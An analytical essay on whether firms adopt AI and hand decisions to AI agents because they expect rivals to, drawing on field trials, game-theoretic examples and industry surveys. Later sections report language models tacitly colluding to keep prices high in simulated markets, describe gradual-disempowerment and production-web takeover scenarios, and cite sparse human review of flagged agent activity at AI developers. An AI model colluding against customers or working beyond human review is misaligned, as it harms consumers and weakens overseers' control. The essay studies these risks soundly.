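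The experiment by Anderson and colleagues isolates anticipation most cleanly. Once a rival had invested, nothing was left to take, so participants could invest early only because they expected a rival to. However, the stakes were small, and the experimenters told participants how many rivals they had.

Among studies of real firms, the drive-in study comes closest to showing that firms adopted early to forestall rivals. It found fewer early openings in the largest markets, which is hard to explain by owners copying one another or hearing the same news. Schmidt-Dengler also separates the two motives, but only by relying on his model. The estimate that preemption increased early drive-in openings by up to 40 per cent depends on a model too. The scientists Hill and Stein studied hurried before any rival had published, which also suggests that they were anticipating rivals.

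The cash machine studies mainly measure what banks did after rivals had adopted the machines, and the trading data do not distinguish firms that feared losing from firms that had already lost. Lin's finding of complementarity would hold whether firms were anticipating losses or responding to them.

None of the studies of banks, hospitals or theatres recorded what the owners expected their rivals to do. The researchers inferred those expectations from the owners' choices, using a model that assumes the owners forecast one another correctly. If an owner opened a drive-in two years early because he wrongly believed a rival was about to build, the researchers would infer that the location was good.

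## Do firms adopt AI because they expect their rivals to?

Three randomized trials, including the Italian one already described, test the role of firms' expectations more directly than the studies of banks, hospitals and drive-ins could. In these trials, researchers told some randomly chosen firms how many others had adopted. If firms adopt AI partly because they expect rivals to, a manager who learns that rivals are further ahead than she thought should plan to adopt more AI herself.

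### Most firms think too few rivals have adopted

For *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) added questions to a Bank of Italy survey. Between February and May 2025, about 3,080 Italian firms with at least 20 employees estimated what share of firms of their own size and sector already used AI or robots. On average, they guessed 24.6 percentage points too low. Among firms that received no information, 93 per cent guessed at least 2.5 points too low and 2 per cent were about right.

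Part of that gap may come from what the researchers counted as the right answer. They took it from the previous year's survey and included firms that only planned to introduce AI or robots by the end of 2024, so a firm that planned to buy a robot and never did still counted as an adopter. Cullen and colleagues argue that the resulting figure is more likely too low, because other firms will have adopted in early 2025. Abandoned plans could hardly explain a gap of nearly 25 points.

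Baumann and colleagues asked only about AI, in a survey that the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Commission ran in the last quarter of 2025. Their sample was 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries. Each firm estimated what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, both in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy combined. In the version that the US National Bureau of Economic Research published in June 2026, the estimates were 14 percentage points too low for the firm's own country and 7 points too low for the three large countries.

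Baumann and colleagues put the gap above twenty points in the summary of the ECB's version of the same paper, but give figures of 14 and 7 in the introduction. The smaller figures fit the rest of the data better. Firms guessed on average that about 16 per cent of their domestic peers had invested, and the true share was about 28 per cent.

The guesses also varied much less between countries than actual investment did. The share of firms that had invested ranged from 20 per cent in Greece to 48 per cent in Austria, but the average guess was between roughly 12 and 22 per cent in every country. In all twelve countries, firms believed that Germany, France and Italy were ahead of their own country, which was true for only five of the twelve.

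Fast growth is one likely reason for these mistakes. AI use among Italian firms rose by about 2 percentage points a year from 2020 to 2024 and then by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, so a manager's impression from eighteen months earlier would have been badly out of date. Firms may also keep quiet about a technology that gives them an advantage. Cullen and colleagues point to evidence that news of adoption travels through informal contacts between owners and board members.

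Managers' estimates and forecasts of their rivals' AI use were both low, whereas the estimates should have been too high if exaggerated fears about rivals were driving firms into AI. The Italian firms that received no information expected, on average, only 19.3 per cent of their rivals to use AI or robots by 2027. Yet 52 per cent of these firms planned to be using generative AI themselves by then, and 48 per cent planned to use predictive AI, which makes forecasts from data. Given that average, no more than four firms in ten can have expected half or more of their rivals to adopt. A good number of firms must therefore have planned to use AI while expecting most of their rivals not to, presumably for other reasons.

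### What firms planned once they knew

After the Italian firms made their guesses, a random half read the figure for their own size and sector. All the firms then forecast how many rivals would use the technologies by 2027 and gave their own plans for that year.

Firms moved about a quarter of the way from their own guess towards the figure they read. They also expected growth, so each point added to their estimate of current adoption raised their forecast for 2027 by about 1.47 points. A firm that guessed 20 per cent and then read 45 would raise its estimate of current adoption to 26.5 per cent, and its forecast for 2027 by 6.5 × 1.47, or 9.6 points. Across the trial, the information raised the average forecast by 8.1 points, from 19.3 to 27.4 per cent.

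The share of firms planning to use robots rose from 37.6 to 44.3 per cent (p = 0.029). Among the half of firms that had underestimated their rivals most, it rose by 11.2 percentage points. But the share planning to use predictive AI was only 2.1 points higher among informed firms, and the share planning to use generative AI was 0.2 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Cullen and colleagues estimated the effect of expecting more rivals to adopt by comparing how much reading the true figure changed firms' forecasts with how much it changed their plans. For each percentage point by which a firm had underestimated its rivals' adoption, reading the true figure raised its forecast by 0.339 points and its chance of planning to use robots by 0.242 points. Dividing the change in plans by the change in forecasts gives about 0.7, in line with the published estimate of 0.704.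 So a firm that expects one more rival in a hundred to adopt becomes about 0.7 points more likely to plan to use robots. The method assumes that the information affects plans only by changing the forecast.

The estimate of 0.704 is below the one-for-one response that Cooper and John's model requires for more than one equilibrium, but the margin of error extends from about 0.3 to 1.1. The forecast also covered rivals' use of AI or robots, while the plan covered only robots. The trial therefore shows that Italian firms' plans for robots are strategic complements, but not whether the response is strong enough for an industry to get stuck at one level of adoption or another.

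For AI, the same calculation gives 0.02 for predictive and 0.07 for generative AI, with margins of error that reach about 0.5. Cullen and colleagues warn that this does not prove there is no effect. They suggest that any effect might be weaker than for robots because so many firms already planned to use AI that there was less room for an increase. Firms also mostly use AI experimentally, they suggest, so news that rivals are trying it may not seem urgent. The median share of investment going to AI and robots was 15.5 per cent among firms that used robots extensively and 4 per cent among extensive users of AI.

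The figure may be another reason, since it combined AI and robots. A furniture maker that read that half its rivals used one or the other could reasonably have assumed this meant robots. Or AI may pay for itself at many firms whatever their rivals do, so news about rivals would not affect whether they adopt it.

The European trial avoided the first of these problems by asking about AI alone. Interviewers told a random half of the firms what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in the three large countries. The informed firms then planned to put 10.13 per cent of their investment over the next twelve months into AI, against 8.33 per cent for the others (p < 0.001). The two groups had used AI to almost the same extent beforehand.

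The information raised firms' forecasts for domestic rivals by 4.3 points and for the three large countries by 3.3. Baumann and colleagues could estimate the effects of the two forecasts separately because some firms had been further off about their own country and others about the large ones. The response to domestic rivals was the 0.570 points per point mentioned earlier. The response to the large countries was −0.224, which is not significantly different from zero. Together these estimates imply an increase of 4.3 × 0.570 − 3.3 × 0.224, or about 1.7 points, close to the 1.8 measured in the trial.

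That increase is better evidence about the size of AI budgets than about adoption. Of the firms that received no information, 78 per cent already expected to spend something on AI, and the researchers found no reliable effect on whether a firm would spend anything. The trial therefore cannot show that fear of rivals persuaded a firm without AI to start using it. Some of the "accurate" figures were also unreliable because they were based on few firms. The researchers calculated them for 96 groups, defined by country, sector and size, with an average of 56 firms in each, but the smallest group had three.

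Baumann et al. and Cullen et al. both conclude that firms invest too little because they underestimate their rivals' adoption, and suggest that governments publicise adoption rates. This assumes the extra investment would be worthwhile. But a firm that buys a robot only because it has learned that its rivals have them might have been better off if none of them had bought one.

### Fear of rivals or learning from them

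Either the competition channel or the learning channel could explain why informed firms raised their plans. Both teams tried to separate the two by looking at how many firms share a market. A monopolist could still learn from firms elsewhere but has no rival to fear. So if fear explains the response, the response should be weaker in concentrated markets, where a few firms hold most of the sales. The table gives the estimated effect on a firm's own plans, in points, for each additional point in the share of rivals it expects to adopt.

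| | Italy: chance of planning robots | Twelve EU countries: share of investment going to AI |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 0.704 | 0.570 |
| Firms in less concentrated markets | 0.567 | 0.803 |
| Firms in more concentrated markets | 0.734 | 0.418 |

The European results suggest fear and the Italian ones, if anything, learning, but both comparisons are weak evidence. The Italian difference of 0.17 has a standard error of about 0.4, so it could easily be due to chance. In the European trial, the information moved the forecasts of firms in less concentrated markets too weakly for the estimate of 0.803 to be reliable, as Baumann and colleagues acknowledge.

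The comparison would be hard to interpret even with better data, because fear of rivals need not fall steadily as a market becomes more concentrated. That fear must disappear in a monopoly, but the two headphone shops, as the only sellers, are in a highly concentrated market and each has a lot to fear from the other. A shop among five hundred loses little when any one of the others installs an agent.

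The results by firm size are more consistent. In Italy the estimate was 0.929 for firms with small market shares and 0.358 for those with large ones. In the European trial it was 0.835 for firms with low turnover and 0.430 for the rest. But the Italian difference is again not significant, and the European estimate for smaller firms again rests on weak movement in forecasts. Small firms may well have more to fear from falling behind, though they may also have more to learn.

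Firms' indifference to the three large countries points more directly to fear of rivals, since a firm has less to fear from companies abroad. Baumann and colleagues are more cautious, because their model predicts the same result if firms are learning from each other's choices. If foreign firms work under different laws and serve different customers, a firm can learn less from them about whether AI would be profitable at home.

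Firms did use the foreign figures when they forecast AI investment in their own country, though. Each extra point that they believed the large countries had already reached added 0.42 to the forecast, against 0.75 for each point at home. They evidently thought that what happened in Germany, France and Italy helped predict what their own rivals would do. If they had also seen it as evidence of whether AI is profitable, higher foreign figures should have raised their own plans directly, but that did not happen. This favours the competition channel, but only weakly, because the estimate for foreign rivals is imprecise.

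The German trial tests the effect of learning separately. Menkhoff (2024), in *Firms' AI Adoption*, registered a plan to divide about 6,000 firms into three groups in June 2024. One group received no information, a second read about studies that found large productivity gains from generative AI, and the third read how many firms in its own industry used AI. The productivity studies contain no news about rivals, so any response to them must come from learning about the technology.

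Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, reports that firms came to expect more from AI's productivity potential after the treatments, as the learning channel requires. This happened whatever they had believed before, although they remained just as uncertain about it. But firms that already used AI also cut their prices after learning how many competitors had adopted it. Expecting rivals' costs to fall would give a firm an obvious reason to do that at once, whereas learning only that AI works well would not.

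Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their business when they read the industry figures. Fear of falling behind should have made them less optimistic, since they had just learned that others were ahead. They may have taken the figures as good news about what AI could do for them, in which case the same information was a warning to some firms and encouragement to others.

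The figures for German industries came from a survey a year earlier. Over that year, AI use among German firms doubled from 13.3 to 27 per cent, according to the ifo Institute's *More Companies in Germany Using Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so many managers must have read numbers that were already far too low. A manager who had correctly guessed 25 per cent might have wrongly concluded that she had overestimated her rivals.

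Cullen and colleagues cite a trial in which Abebe and colleagues studied how competition affects Ethiopian firms' investment in management training. The firms in that trial did not see their competitors as a threat.

### From plans to purchases

The Italian and European firms stated their plans right after reading about their rivals in the same survey. Some of those plans will not be carried out because the manager forgets, the bank refuses a loan or the price turns out higher than expected. Managers may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Cullen and colleagues doubt this, because the same wish to please should have raised the answers about AI as well as those about robots. In the European trial, it should also have raised the answers of firms that read about foreign rivals, as it did for those that read about domestic ones.

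A follow-up of the Italian firms would answer some of these doubts. Cullen (2025), in *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, registered one for about twelve months after the experiment, in the spring of 2026. The team also hoped to match the firms' answers with official records, such as customs and tax data, which might show whether informed firms went on to buy from companies that sell robots. The February 2026 revision of the paper still contains only the 2025 answers.

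The team registered the trial on 12 June 2025, after it had analysed those answers, so registration can constrain the follow-up but not the results so far. Baumann and colleagues registered their trial beforehand, as *Innovation Across Borders*, and predicted there that firms would revise their beliefs up or down according to how far off they had been. Their June 2026 paper reports only firms' plans, which cover the twelve months to about the end of 2026.

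Menkhoff found that where the treatments had raised beliefs about AI, firms were more likely to have adopted it a year later, but only if the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. That condition makes sense, since persuading someone who cannot approve a purchase should not change much. It also makes the result weaker than one that holds for all firms, but this is the only one of the three trials to link information to actual adoption. Menkhoff attributes the adoption to beliefs about productivity, and so to learning more than to fear.

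According to the trade publication TechInformed, a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' expected use of AI with their actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. At the end of 2025, slightly over 20 per cent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

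Firms' plans for AI have therefore become a better guide to adoption than they were when the technology was new. But the match is between totals, so firms that planned to adopt and didn't may have cancelled out firms that adopted without planning to. An informed firm in the Italian trial could be either kind.

### What managers give as their reasons

In the ECB and European Commission's survey, firms that used AI chose their two main reasons for doing so from a list. Improving core processes came first with 28 per cent, followed by improving other processes (25), research and innovation (14), lower personnel costs (12) and a wider range of products (9). None of these reasons concerns rivals. Firms that used little or no AI most often said this was because they saw no use for it or lacked the skills.

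Managers who appear to adopt AI for what it does for the firm may be acting out of fear that their rivals will adopt it. A manager who buys an AI agent for that reason still has to use it for something, and if she uses it to set prices, she can honestly tick "core processes" on a survey. Her answer describes what the agent does, but it doesn't show whether she would have bought it this year if she had been sure that no rival would. A fixed list of answers may also give her no way to report a worry about competitors.

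According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Economic Analysis found that the reasons early American adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. Those managers may have misjudged AI's effects, or named the most respectable of several motives.

### When adoption runs ahead of profit

*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. McKinsey advises companies on AI, so it has an interest in showing that large firms are moving quickly, and less interest in showing that profits have not followed.

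These figures would look the same if no company had considered its rivals, so they don't show that companies are in a race like the headphone shops', installing agents that are not yet profitable because they expect others to.

*AI Productivity and Labor* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) uses the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson to explain why a technology with many uses can raise productivity in the long run while measured productivity stalls or even falls at first. Firms must retrain people and reorganise work before the gains arrive.

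Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent costs a shop 5 in its first year, mostly in staff time, and then brings in 3 a year. An owner who ignores the other shop has good reason to buy it, because she will recover her money during the third year. A second owner's agent will never earn back its cost, but she buys it because she expects the other shop to have one and would lose even more without it. After a year, both owners have an agent and neither has made a profit from it, so a survey at that point would count them the same way.

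Much AI use is also too light to affect profits, whether a firm is trying out a system because its managers are curious or because a competitor has announced one. The ECB found that about 70 per cent of euro-area firms report some use of AI, but only 7 per cent call their use significant, and that share is similar among small and large firms.

The two explanations have different implications for later profits. If firms are learning slowly, the first to adopt should be the first to report profits, and a firm with no close rivals should go through the same period of low profits as any other. If firms are adopting because they expect their rivals to, that period should be worst where rivalry is strongest. Profits there may not recover even when every firm has learned to use the technology, because the savings go to customers through lower prices. The price cuts among German firms that already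 used AI fit the second explanation, but they don't settle the question, because a firm that had adopted AI for its own reasons might also lower its prices once it learned that its rivals had caught up.

Researchers would need to know when each firm adopted, how many close rivals it had and what it earned in each of the following years to choose between the explanations. The Italian team plans to link its survey to official records, which could supply part of this data for about 3,000 firms. McKinsey's totals cannot, because they combine new and earlier adopters. When adoption rises, the many firms still in their first year would hold down the share reporting a profit, even if every earlier adopter had begun to earn one.

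## Why would owners hand decisions to AI agents before competition forces them to?

The trials with Italian, European and German firms measured whether managers planned to use AI or spend money on it. They didn't measure whether a person would keep approving the AI's decisions. An owner can double her spending on agents and still have a manager confirm every price, so the trials can't show why owners hand decisions over.

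### The argument for handing over early

Suppose each headphone shop now has an agent that suggests prices and a manager who accepts or changes every suggestion. According to the following argument, both owners will soon stop requiring a manager's approval.

1. Each agent does what its owner wants, so an owner who drops the approval does not give up her aims.
2. Approval costs wages, and every new price waits until the manager has looked at it.
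3. The owner expects the other shop to drop its approval, and expects to lose customers if she does so later.
4. She therefore drops hers now, and the other owner reasons in the same way.
5. At that point neither shop has failed or lost a sale through keeping its manager.
6. When most owners have done the same, people decide much less in the trade as a whole, although nobody set out to achieve that.

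Suppose, with invented numbers, that the manager's checks prevent mistakes worth 3 a day and his time costs 1. Waiting for him also loses sales worth 1 a day if prices at the other shop wait for a manager too, and 4 a day if the other shop's agent acts alone. Approval then leaves the owner 1 a day better off in the first case and 2 a day worse off in the second. If she puts the chance that the other shop drops its approval at $p$, she should drop hers when

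$$1 + (1 + 3p) > 3, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

As in the earlier coordination game, this threshold falls as agents improve, and it reaches zero when the checks prevent mistakes worth only 2 a day. Expectations about rivals therefore matter only while agents are good enough that requiring approval may not be worthwhile, but still make enough mistakes that it could be.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes what might follow across a whole society. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work and cooperation to function. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken, and people might never recover them, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. For example, a headphone shop's manager who refuses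 to mislead customers influences the shop in a way that its owner may never have written down, and that influence ends when the shop no longer needs him.

Decision-makers everywhere are expected to face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist are expected to eventually lose their place to those who do not. The owners of the headphone shops reduce human involvement sooner because they foresee this selection.

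Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) tells a story in which competing companies first buy software that helps managers, then let it replace managers, sometimes up to the chief executive. The companies that automate more make deals faster and trade increasingly with one another, until they form what Critch calls a production web, which people can no longer steer and which uses up resources that people need. He calls such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic" because it would lead to much the same result whichever people or machines carried out its steps. Replacing one company's owner with a more cautious one changes little if competitors then take its customers.

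One objection is that an owner whose agent does what she wants could tell it to look for a way to avoid handing over decisions early. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes research in which programs that can read each other's code cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents might likewise each keep seeking human approval as long as the other did. Each owner would have to reveal her agent's code and prove to the other that her shop was running it.

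The assumption that agents do what their owners want is optimistic. Hadfield and Koh compare instructing an agent to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation, and conclude that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". An owner who shares that doubt has a further reason to keep her manager, which the numbers above don't include.

### What an owner gains by dropping approval

A process can go only as fast as its slowest stage allows, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to companies that use agents to develop AI. Anthropic, one of these companies, reports that its model Claude spends about 80 per cent of session time waiting for human input.

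If an agent spends 80 per cent of a ten-hour session waiting for a person, it works for only two hours. Making the agent ten times faster shortens the session to 8.2 hours, while removing the waiting shortens it to two. Once the agent is ten times faster, removing the waiting cuts the session from 8.2 hours to 12 minutes. The proportional gain from removing the person therefore grows as agents get faster, whatever rivals do. The 80 per cent figure overstates the delay to a whole project, though, because one person can run several sessions at once, and some of the waiting may be for new instructions rather than approval.

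Dropping human approval can also commit a firm to a bargaining position. Suppose a shop's agent may pay a supplier at most 20 for a pair of headphones. If the supplier knows that the manager can approve 22, it will hold out until someone calls the manager. If nobody can overrule the agent, the supplier must choose between 20 and no sale. Thomas Schelling made this general point in 1960. Hadfield and Koh add that an owner usually wants a negotiator less desperate to agree than she is. Such a person is hard to find or train, but she can choose an AI agent's goals quite freely. If both sides choose stubborn agents, deals that would have helped both may fail.

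*Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (John Vickers, 1985) and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, 1987) found the same advantage in competition between firms. An owner can make more profit by telling a manager to pursue something other than profit.

Suppose the two shops order headphones for the season, and the price falls until every pair sells. The profit on each pair is 60 minus the total number of pairs the two shops order. If both owners maximise their own profit, each orders 20 pairs, makes 20 on each pair and earns 400.

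One owner now hands the ordering to an agent and tells it to treat each pair as costing 15 less than it really does, so the agent orders more than she would. The other owner sees this and orders less to protect his price. The agent orders 30 pairs and he orders 15. Each pair makes a profit of 15, so she earns 450 and he earns 225.

If both owners hand ordering to agents, each does best by telling the agent to treat a pair as costing 12 less than it does. Each shop then orders 24 pairs and earns 12 on each, for a total of 288. Both agents follow their instructions exactly, but both owners earn less than when they ordered for themselves, and customers pay less.

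Handing decisions to an AI agent is worth 50 to a shop owner if the rival shop does not do it and 63 if it does. If an agent costs less than 50, each owner buys one whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If it costs 55, an owner buys one only if she thinks the other is more than 38 per cent likely to buy one, so both may do so because each expects the other to.

Handing decisions to an agent commits the owner only if the rival can see the agent's instructions and believes that no manager will cancel them. An owner who keeps the power to approve orders therefore gets the agent's speed in preparing them but not the commitment. The instructions an owner would want to commit to also depend on how firms compete. Fershtman and Judd found that owners who compete by setting prices rather than quantities prefer managers who are less aggressive than themselves, which raises prices.

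### What pricing algorithms have done so far

Retailers have used algorithms to set prices for years, so pricing gives the best evidence on whether slower rivals lose out. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay (2023) collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from five large online retailers. Some retailers could change prices every hour, and others only once a day or once a week. The faster retailers responded quickly to the slower ones' price changes and charged less for the same products. But in Brown and MacKay's model, these differences in speed can raise prices overall.

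Suppose two headphone shops compete and some customers prefer one because it is nearer, so that each shop sells 24 pairs, minus twice its own price, plus the other shop's price. Neither pays anything for its stock. If both owners set prices at the same moment, each charges 8 and earns 128. Now suppose one shop gets an agent that responds at once to the other shop's price, which the other owner sets in the morning and leaves. She knows that the agent will raise its price if she raises hers, so she charges 8.57. The agent charges 8.14. The shop with the agent earns 132.6 and the other earns 128.6.

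The slow owner has lost customers but still earns slightly more than before. If she also bought an agent and the two shops again set prices at the same time, both would be back at 128. In this example, one shop's speed reduces the other's gain from speed, so the fear of being late is mistaken. But if all customers bought from the cheaper shop, the agent would undercut any price above cost, and the slow shop would sell nothing. The argument for handing decisions over early therefore depends on how readily customers switch.

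The German petrol stations that Assad and colleagues studied are closer to the case with loyal customers. The researchers did not know when stations had adopted pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices and how fast it responded to others. Average margins stayed the same until both competing stations had adopted, which gives little support to a station owner's fear of being late, although margins don't show how many drivers each station gained or lost. The researchers also used decisions at a brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations, so some stations may have adopted because their brand chose the software, regardless of nearby rivals.

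In an earlier version of the study, the rise in margins appeared about a year after both stations had adopted. In the headphone example, two agents that learned to keep prices high could reach a price of 12, at which each shop earns 144. A lone adopter gains 4.6 and a second adopter gains 15.4, so the owners' choices become complements, meaning each gains more from adopting if the other does too. If an agent cost 10, neither owner would buy one alone, but both would if each expected the other to. This self-fulfilling expectation would benefit the owners, while their customers would pay higher prices.

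Newer agents may behave in the same way without training on prices. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) let language models, mainly GPT-4, choose how much simulated firms produced and invested. The models saw past prices, total output and their own profits, but not the rules that connected them. They chose well against rivals that always picked the most profitable response, but held back output and kept prices high when they played one another. The highest prices were either two or three times the competitive level, as the paper's findings give 200 per cent of that level but its abstract gives "200% above" it.

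In the headphone example with orders, owners wanted agents that ordered too much, while the language models ordered too little. Deshpande and Jacobson did not let owners choose the models' goals, so their experiment does not test strategic delegation. But it suggests that two owners who install similar agents and leave them to maximise profit might avoid the price war they feared.

### Preparing without letting go

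Suppliers sell the same models to everyone, so an owner who hands decisions to an agent first stays ahead only until her rival sets up the same agent. In the earlier coordination game, if an owner could follow her rival within a month, handing over first was worthwhile only if she was at least 92 per cent sure that he would hand over too.

Large companies need longer to rebuild their processes around agents. Between April and June 2026, the consultancy Deloitte surveyed 501 American leaders whose organisations were at least trying out agents. Only 31 per cent expected to rebuild half or more of their processes within two years, and 74 per cent within four. A company that starts this work after its rival has finished could be behind for years.

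But an owner can do most of this work without handing over any decisions. She can connect the agent to the stock records, set limits on its prices and compare its suggestions with her manager's choices for a year. If the other shop then stops requiring human approval, she can do the same that afternoon. This seriously weakens the argument, because the fear of a long delay justifies preparing early but not handing over decisions early.

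To react to a rival shop handing decisions to AI agents, an owner would have to notice the change. This is easy with prices, because a shop that reprices forty times in one night is not waiting for a manager to approve each change. Outsiders can see much less of a rival's decisions about credit or stock.

Early adopters could keep some advantages after rivals catch up, such as records of how customers responded or staff who know how to supervise agents. PYMNTS's *51% of Executives Say Internal Barriers Hold AI Back More Than Technology* reports that 24 per cent of the large American companies in the top third of its AI index grew revenue by more than 15 per cent a year, compared with 12 per cent of those in the bottom third. PYMNTS, which covers payments and business technology, warns that this is a correlation and not a cause. Fast-growing companies also have more money to spend on agents.

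### Taking decisions back

An owner can change a setting to require the manager's approval again, but the work may have grown in the meantime. Suppose the manager used to set 40 prices a day and the agent now changes 2,000. At a minute each, checking them all would take 33 hours a day, which is more than four full-time people could do. To restore the approval, the owner would have to give up most of the price changes, which she may think she needs to keep up with a rival that makes as many.

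Companies that develop AI already have this difficulty. Anthropic's reports suggest that staff now examine 50 warnings a week. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, clearing 5,000 warnings from an incident would take nearly two years. The paper acknowledges that staff could presumably work faster in an emergency.

Dependence on a supplier is another obstacle. In a study by the Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services, only 7 per cent of companies had a company-wide plan to keep working through a change of AI provider, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav. AI can also make it unclear who is responsible for a decision, as 37 per cent of respondents reported when the market research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above 500 million dollars, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*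 (2026).

Most companies still seem to have the staff to take decisions back from AI agents. StartupCafe's Romanian report *79% dintre companii folosesc deja agenți AI în activitatea curentă* describes a survey by the services company Genpact in which 92 per cent of respondents who used agents in daily work had kept or increased their number of employees. But these companies may not have kept the same people, or let them practise the decisions that agents now make.

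If an owner can easily go back to approving the agent's decisions, handing them over early is less dangerous, but it is also a weaker commitment. A rival who expects the manager to start approving decisions again next month has no reason to order fewer headphones.

### Does liability hold owners back?

A court or regulator may be harsher on a firm if nobody checked a decision that harmed a customer than if a person made an honest mistake. Suppose this adds an expected cost of 1 a day to unapproved decisions in the example with the two managers. The owner then stops requiring her approval only if she thinks the other shop is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, up from one-third. The other owner faces the same law, so she also has reason to think he is less likely to stop requiring his.

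Express Computer's *Genpact and HFS Research* describes an earlier Genpact survey of 545 senior executives, in which only 22 per cent of organisations were comfortable giving agents broad autonomy. The main obstacles to doing so were regulatory exposure, damage to reputation, decisions that nobody could explain and unclear accountability. The most common obstacle to adopting agents at all was unprepared business processes, which 33 per cent named. Fear of blame therefore seems to affect the handing over of decisions more than it affects adoption.

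TCS (2026) also found that security, risk and governance influenced how companies deployed AI more than cost or speed did. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 45 per cent ranked strong governance and responsible use among their highest priorities, compared with 26 per cent for deploying AI as quickly as possible. Executives may admit to caution more readily than to haste, but these answers are hard to reconcile with a general rush to deploy AI.

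Liability should matter least where mistakes mainly hurt the firm that makes them. A shop that misprices headphones loses a sale or some profit, but a lender that wrongly refuses credit harms someone who may sue. Deloitte found that companies were expanding their use of agents mostly in repeatable, lower-risk work such as customer service and IT. If liability protects human approval at all, it probably does so for longer in medicine and lending than in retail pricing.

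### How much authority agents had in 2026

In a Harvard Business Review survey in late 2025, 9 per cent of organisations said they had fully deployed agents, and half were trying them out or exploring uses (Fortune, 2025). Most were not ready to let agents make unsupervised decisions that affected finances, customers or staff.

Surveys from 2026 differ widely on how far this had changed. *EXECUTIVES LIKE AI'S PRODUCTIVITY BOOST, BUT FEW TRUST IT TO ACT* (Gadgets Magazine, 2026) gives the sample size for the TCS survey, and *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills) gives the sample size for Genpact's second survey.

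| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| TCS | 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries | 10 per cent let agents carry out decisions without human approval in several business functions |
| PYMNTS | large American companies | 20 per cent would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently |
| Genpact, in StartupCafe | 2,005 executives in 17 industries | AI leads or fully manages 40 per cent of decision processes |
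| Vanson Bourne, in Help Net Security | 3,600 decision-makers at large companies | more than half have AI that can act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval |

Much of the disagreement comes from the surveys asking different questions. Genpact's figure more than doubled in a year to 40 per cent, but people still made or checked the decision at every stage in at least 87 per cent of cases. AI therefore acted without a person at some stage in at most 13 per cent of cases, which is close to TCS's figure, although Genpact counted cases and TCS counted companies. PYMNTS's 20 per cent includes companies that would require approval, so the share willing to let agents act alone must be smaller.

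Vanson Bourne asked about any AI that respondents' teams used, including software that automates routine office steps. Its figure includes systems that act alone only within narrow rules. A company with one such system would count towards Vanson Bourne's majority but not TCS's 10 per cent. Respondents also reported what they believed their teams' systems could do, and some may have been wrong.

An owner could use either figure to estimate what her rivals are doing. In the example with the two managers, she drops her approval if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other shop will do the same. She would keep her manager based on the TCS figure but let him go based on Vanson Bourne's. TCS, Genpact and Deloitte all sell services that help companies use AI, so their figures are partly advertising.

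The clearest sign of anticipation in these surveys comes from Deloitte's interview with the head of data science products at a life sciences company, who feared that without a move towards autonomous agents, "maybe in five or ten years, we will find ourselves irrelevant in the market". By the speaker's account, no rival had yet overtaken the company. Of all Deloitte's respondents, 15 per cent had reached large-scale use of coordinated agents, and 61 per cent expected most of their agents to be largely autonomous within four years.

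Firms' willingness to give AI agents authority has sometimes changed quickly. According to PYMNTS (2026), nearly all the firms it surveyed in August 2025 refused to give agents any meaningful authority, but by November nearly 40 per cent of product leaders would allow some autonomous access. PYMNTS attributes the change to the growing cost of inaction. Three months is too short for many cautious firms to have failed, so their elimination by competitors cannot explain the change. Improvements in the agents could explain it just as well as fear of rivals, and the leaders were reporting what they would allow, not what they had done.

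Vanson Bourne came closer to asking about rivalry. In its survey, 87 per cent of respondents thought their company needed to authorise AI initiatives faster to stay competitive. But they were probably thinking of the sign-off for a new project, not a manager's approval of each decision. In the same survey, 91 per cent also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control.

### Handoff at the companies that make the agents

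If any owners hand decisions to AI agents early, the companies that develop AI will probably be among them. They get the most capable agents first, and they may stay ahead if their models help to build better ones. A headphone shop is less likely to keep a lead, because its rivals can rent the same agent. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, cite the companies' own expectation that an early advantage could become a lasting lead.

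"Handoff" here means the transfer of AI research and development to agents, which includes doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Companies have handed over more of the work than of the reviewing or decision-making. By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged.

Owners have largely handed over the review of agents' work too. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people look at about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from these figures that people review at most about one record in a million. OpenAI's reports imply that people review between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its agents' coding sessions.

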